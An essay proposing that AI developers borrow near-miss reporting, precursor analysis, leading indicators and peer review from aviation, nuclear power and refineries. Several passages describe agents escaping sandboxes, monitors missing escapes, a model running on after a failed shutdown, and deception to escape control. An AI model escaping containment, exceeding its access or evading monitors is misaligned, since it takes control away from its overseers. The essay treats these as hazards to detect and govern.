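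If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is not competent. A regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the report itself in an enforcement case, except for information about accidents and crimes.

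Two analysts, who may be former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They can call the reporter to ask why something happened. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original. NASA has no authority to fix hazards itself, so when a report reveals one, NASA warns whoever can fix it.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. Since 1976 it has sent 7,436 warnings, about one for every 280 reports. After one warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged to correct them. These examples, which come from the programme's own account, show that reports lead to fixes, but not how many accidents the fixes prevented.

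The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Pilots choose whether to report, so a rise could mean more incidents, more flights or more trust in NASA. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how common a type of report is. NASA (2017) says the system is for detecting weak signals and generating hypotheses, and expressly not for whistleblowing, so a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers would need a different procedure.

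An AI developer's board could receive a quarterly list, without names, of the hazards that staff had reported to a neutral outside body and what managers had done about each. The most useful entries would probably be those that several people had reported and nobody had fixed. Computers already record much of what AI agents do, but staff can explain why someone dismissed an alert or kept an old permission in place.

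### Calculating how close an event came to disaster

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators brought the reactor under control. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there misread the signs, and about half the core melted.

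In 1978, an expert committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts use a computer model of each plant to estimate the probability that an event would have led to core damage. The model uses event trees and fault trees.

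The analysts count anything that failed as a failure, and they allow for the chance that each safeguard that worked might have failed. This directly counters outcome bias, because a lucky result does not make the event look safe.

If equipment at a nuclear plant was faulty but nothing set off an emergency, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how much the fault, while it lasted, raised the probability of core damage. An increase of at least one in a million makes the event a precursor. If the increase is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress.

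#### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the coolant in. The lining had not burst, so a record of accidents would not have included the damage.

The NRC's analysts considered what would have happened if it had:

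1. Coolant would have escaped through the hole, and emergency pumps would have replaced it from a tank.
2. Once the tank was empty, the pumps would have had to draw water from the bottom of the reactor building.
3. Debris could have blocked the screen through which that water flowed, or damaged the high-pressure pumps. The plant had weaknesses in both places, which its staff discovered on different dates.
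4. Without water, the core would have overheated.

The analysts concluded that these faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC's summary does not give the probability of each step, but invented figures show how the faults combine. If the lining had a 6% chance of bursting and the emergency cooling then had a 10% chance of failing, the result would be

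0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006.

Someone who examined only the hole, and assumed that the emergency cooling would work, would have greatly underestimated the danger.

#### What the precursors show over time

The following table counts the events that the NRC lists as significant precursors since 1977. It leaves out the accident at Three Mile Island, as the NRC does. The last column adds up the probabilities, which gives a rough estimate of how many core damage accidents to expect from such events.

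| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | 21 | 0.43 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

These plants had one accident with core damage in the first period and none later, so it is hard to tell from accidents alone whether the danger kept falling after 1980. The precursors suggest that it did. They don't prove that the programme was responsible, because regulators and operators changed many things after Three Mile Island, and the NRC has also revised its methods. About 70% of the first total comes from one event, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978.

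The list also shows repeated trouble at one site, Davis-Besse, which appears seven times. A board that saw the same team or system in every quarterly report would know where to ask questions.

#### A ranking for AI agents

An AI developer could rank its near misses the same way. The table uses the invented figures for Larch's coding agent, whose containment fails 1 time in 100 and whose monitoring misses 1 escape in 10.

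| Near miss | Safeguards that worked | Chance that a similar event would cause a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to leave | Sandbox, with the monitor in reserve | 1 in 1,000 |
| An agent leaves the sandbox and the monitor catches it | Monitor | 1 in 10 |
| An agent leaves while the monitor is off, but finds nothing to attack | None | Close to 1 if there had been a target |

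None of the three events did harm, but directors should spend most of their time on the third. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a real case that would rank high. On 20 September 2026, an automatic shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

The estimates would be much less reliable than the NRC's, because nobody has decades of records on how often sandboxes fail. Counting the remaining safeguards would avoid false precision, provided staff counted two safeguards with a shared weakness as one.

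AI developers may also have too many events to study. US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The NRC eliminated 141 in a first check, leaving 24 to analyse (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable limits. If a first check eliminated the same 85% of 10,000 incidents, 1,500 would remain. A developer would have to group similar incidents and analyse one or two from each group, then examine a random sample of the rest in case the check was wrong.

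### Leading indicators after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. An instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and escaped into the open air, where its vapour caught fire.

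The US Chemical Safety Board found that most of the tower's 17 start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels. Managers had not investigated those start-ups as near misses.

BP's managers did watch worker injury rates closely. The Baker Panel, an independent group led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which are common enough to count but have different causes, so the rates can improve even while an alarm on a refinery tower is broken.

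The panel recommended that BP combine lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, with leading indicators, which measure the state of the safeguards. It also wanted an outside monitor to report to BP's board on the company's progress for at least five years. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four levels of indicator. The example below, with invented figures for two quarters, shows how an AI developer could adapt it.

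| Level | Chemical plant | AI developer | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious leak | An agent breaches another organisation | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Smaller leak | An agent leaves its sandbox but causes little harm | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A safety device has to act | A monitor stops an agent | 49 | 35 |
| 4 | Poor maintenance or overdue inspections | Share of tool-using runs monitored | 98% | 70% |

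A board that saw only the first three rows would conclude that safety was stable or improving. The fourth row explains the fall in the third, because the company cut monitoring from 98% of the agents' runs to 70%. If monitors catch every attempt in the runs they cover, and the other runs are similar, there were about 50 attempts in each quarter (49 ÷ 0.98 and 35 ÷ 0.70), so the agents' behavior did not improve.

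Directors could also ask how many repairs from past incidents are overdue, how quickly staff answer serious alerts, and what share of staged escapes the monitors catch. People can manipulate any figure like these. For example, a team could raise the share of runs it monitors by adding thousands of short, harmless ones, so the company should also report the share of computing power used by monitored runs and list every unmonitored run that had internet access.

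The evidence that better indicators prevent disasters is mixed. The Texas City investigation makes a strong case that the wrong indicators can hide danger, but BP suffered another catastrophe after receiving the panel's advice. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working for BP, killing 11 people. The right indicators are of little use if executives still celebrate the wrong ones, and managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

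### People who can refuse an exception

Even good evidence may not change a decision if the people who receive it are trying to meet a deadline. Before the loss of *Columbia*, the managers responsible for the space shuttle's schedule and budget could also approve exceptions to its technical rules. The investigators recommended giving that power to an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

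NASA created an independent technical authority and revised it in 2006, giving much of the responsibility to engineers at its field centres. Before a shuttle launch that July, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against flying because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. The two accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

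The launch succeeded, but that does not show whether Griffin was right. The episode is better evidence of how the system handled disagreement. Griffin heard the objections and the reasons for them directly, whereas the officials who approved *Challenger*'s last launch had not.

The shuttle's later record cannot settle whether the authority made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew. Before then, it had lost two shuttles in 113 missions. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 successful missions would still have been

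(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

At an AI developer, an equivalent engineer would have to approve any exception to the safety rules, such as running a hacking test without a monitor. The board would receive a list of the exceptions, with the reason and end date for each, and a list of any refusals the chief executive had overruled. OpenAI's September rules, which let the head of safety veto a training run, go further than NASA's arrangement did in 2006. But the board would still need to decide who sets that person's pay and who can dismiss them.

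### Peer review among nuclear operators

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who review documents and watch people work. INPO grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive, who also sees how the company's plants compare with others. A poor grade can raise the company's insurance costs.

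The political scientist Joseph Rees describes INPO's hardest early case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it had not improved enough. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a severe assessment of their management, and the two most senior executives soon left. Peer reviewers had identified the problem, but the company made major changes only after the regulator acted.

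US reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the late 1990s than in 1980, which suggests that operators had improved. INPO very likely contributed, but so did the NRC and better equipment. INPO's peer reviews did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

The board of an AI developer would receive a report from engineers who had run similar systems at other companies. These engineers might notice that a monitor had an unusually high false-alarm rate, or that other companies rarely made an exception the developer considered necessary. Outside assessors such as METR could do part of this work, but few of them have managed a large training run.

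Nuclear companies could share such details because most had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and engineers from one could learn valuable secrets by inspecting the other. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has nevertheless proposed that AI developers test one another's models before release. Developers would more easily accept a standing team of inspectors who work for a shared body and are barred from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving.

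### What AI developers must report

Current AI rules mostly require companies to report serious harm to the authorities. They do much less to make companies learn from near misses.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
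| New York, from January 2027 | A serious safety incident | 72 hours |
| Australia (proposed) | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" |

California's definition of a reportable incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and other harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers one kind of near miss, where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore unclear whether the law would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a hacking test.

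OpenAI's incident response plan covers more than the law requires the company to report. Staff look for the root cause of an incident and write a retrospective "if needed". The published plan does not describe estimating how likely a harmless incident was to become serious, or giving directors a ranked list.

Australia may go further because an OpenAI agent accessed its government's Medicare portal in June 2026. The prime minister disclosed the access on 23 September, and the government announced its response on 10 November. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government plans to require companies to report incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, with significant penalties for breaking the rules.

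A government review of the incident also recommended considering ways to protect companies that report near misses. "Limited use" protection would restrict when the authorities could use voluntarily reported information in enforcement. The government has accepted the recommendation, but its announcement of the new law does not mention such protection, and there was no draft law in November.

Aviation's experience supports legal protection for people who report dangers, but NASA's system protects individual pilots and mechanics who made honest mistakes. Extending that protection to companies could let executives knowingly accept a danger and then escape punishment by reporting it. A better law would protect an employee's report fully and a company's report only if the company had learned of the danger recently and fixed it promptly.

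### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could set common rules for these reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

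Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026, and its enforcement powers remain unclear.

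In September, the planners were still debating whether the body should test models itself and how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report. They did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano would bring unusual expertise, but he sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so he would be helping to set standards for a company he oversees.

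The companies have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers, as their model. FINRA has much of its power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have none of this unless its members or a government provided it. INPO, which is also private, has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

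Rival developers also object to coordination on safety. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These critics have their own commercial interests, but they have a good case against letting three companies decide which models their competitors may release. Their case against a shared system for incident reports is much weaker, because such a system would not restrict anyone's products.

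Sam Altman has called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about AI accidents (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). The planned standards body could support this by requiring members to report near misses as well as harm, and by sending warnings to every developer within days. If it only published standards, one company could still learn a lesson without the others hearing of it, as happened with United Airlines in 1974.

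### Obstacles to copying these methods

A report that explains how an agent escaped could help an attacker or show competitors how the developer trains its models. NASA and INPO show that people can share safety lessons without publishing everything. An AI body could send the technical details only to security staff and publish a general description after companies had fixed the flaw. Independent directors should still see the full version, as they will with Transluce's report on OpenAI.

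Written reports of near misses can become evidence in a lawsuit, which may tempt executives to keep them vague. Directors might also prefer not to receive them, though deliberate ignorance could also expose them to liability under *Caremark*. Legal protection for honest reports would remove part of the problem, but companies could start keeping better internal records without it.

With so few AI companies, reports are hard to keep anonymous when only 20 people worked on a training run and everyone in the industry knows which company could have carried it out. Pooling reports from several companies and delaying publication would help. Coordination among so few rivals also attracts suspicion. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law. An agreement limited to safety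 incidents, with smaller developers free to join, would be easier to defend than one that also covered the pace of development.

Developers replace their models often, so a ranking of near misses based on one agent's failure rates would soon be out of date, and staff would have to repeat their staged escapes with each new model. These changes affect leading indicators and approvals for exceptions less, because an overdue repair or an unmonitored run is a problem whichever model the company is using.
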